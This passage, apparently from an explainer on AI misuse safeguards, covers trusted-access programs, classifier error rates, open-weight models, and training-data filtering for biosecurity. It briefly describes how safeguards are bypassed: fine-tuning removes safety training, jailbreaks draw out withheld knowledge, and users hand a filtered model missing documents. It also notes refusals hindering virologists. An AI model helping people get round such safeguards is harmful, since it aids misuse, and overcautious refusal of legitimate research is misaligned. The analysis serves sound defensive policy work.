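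Trusted access tries to separate them by checking who a customer is and what the work is for. The company then gives approved customers a model with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI with GPT-6 Cyber. If the classifier from the example examined 10,000 conversations from suspicious accounts, and 100 of them were dangerous, it would correctly block 95 and wrongly block only about five. Among verified hospital researchers, nearly every block would be a mistake. It therefore makes sense to be strict with suspicious accounts and lenient with verified ones.

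Verification has to happen before an emergency, or paperwork will delay researchers during the outbreak. It also favours large institutions over small laboratories in poor countries, even though the outbreak may start in one of those countries. Since verification only confirms a person's identity, a company still has to watch approved accounts for theft and for the rare insider who means harm.

### Models that anyone can download

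Classifiers, account monitoring and trusted access all depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. Anyone can run an open-weight model elsewhere without these safeguards. A business that hosts the model for customers can add its own filters, but the developer can't make a private user do so. Safety training does come with the parameters, but people can undo it by training the model further.

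Developers can also filter the training data, removing documents that contain the most dangerous technical details so that the model never learns from them. A jailbreak can bring out knowledge that a refusal only withholds, but removing a model's refusals won't produce knowledge it never acquired. Li, Han and colleagues' 2024 experiment provides some indirect support for this, since human testers had less success with biosecurity questions after developers had tried to strip the relevant knowledge from a finished model.

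The method is most promising for biology, where an attacker needs specialised details that appear in relatively few documents. It can do little about planning a shooting, which needs hardly any rare facts, or about cyberattacks, because the skill used to find flaws in software is also needed to fix them. A filter that removes too much will make the model less useful to the virologists who already had trouble with refusals.

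A user can also give a filtered model the missing documents and ask for help understanding them. Finding those documents is a real obstacle for a novice but a small one for an expert. The developer also has to get the filtering right before release, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.
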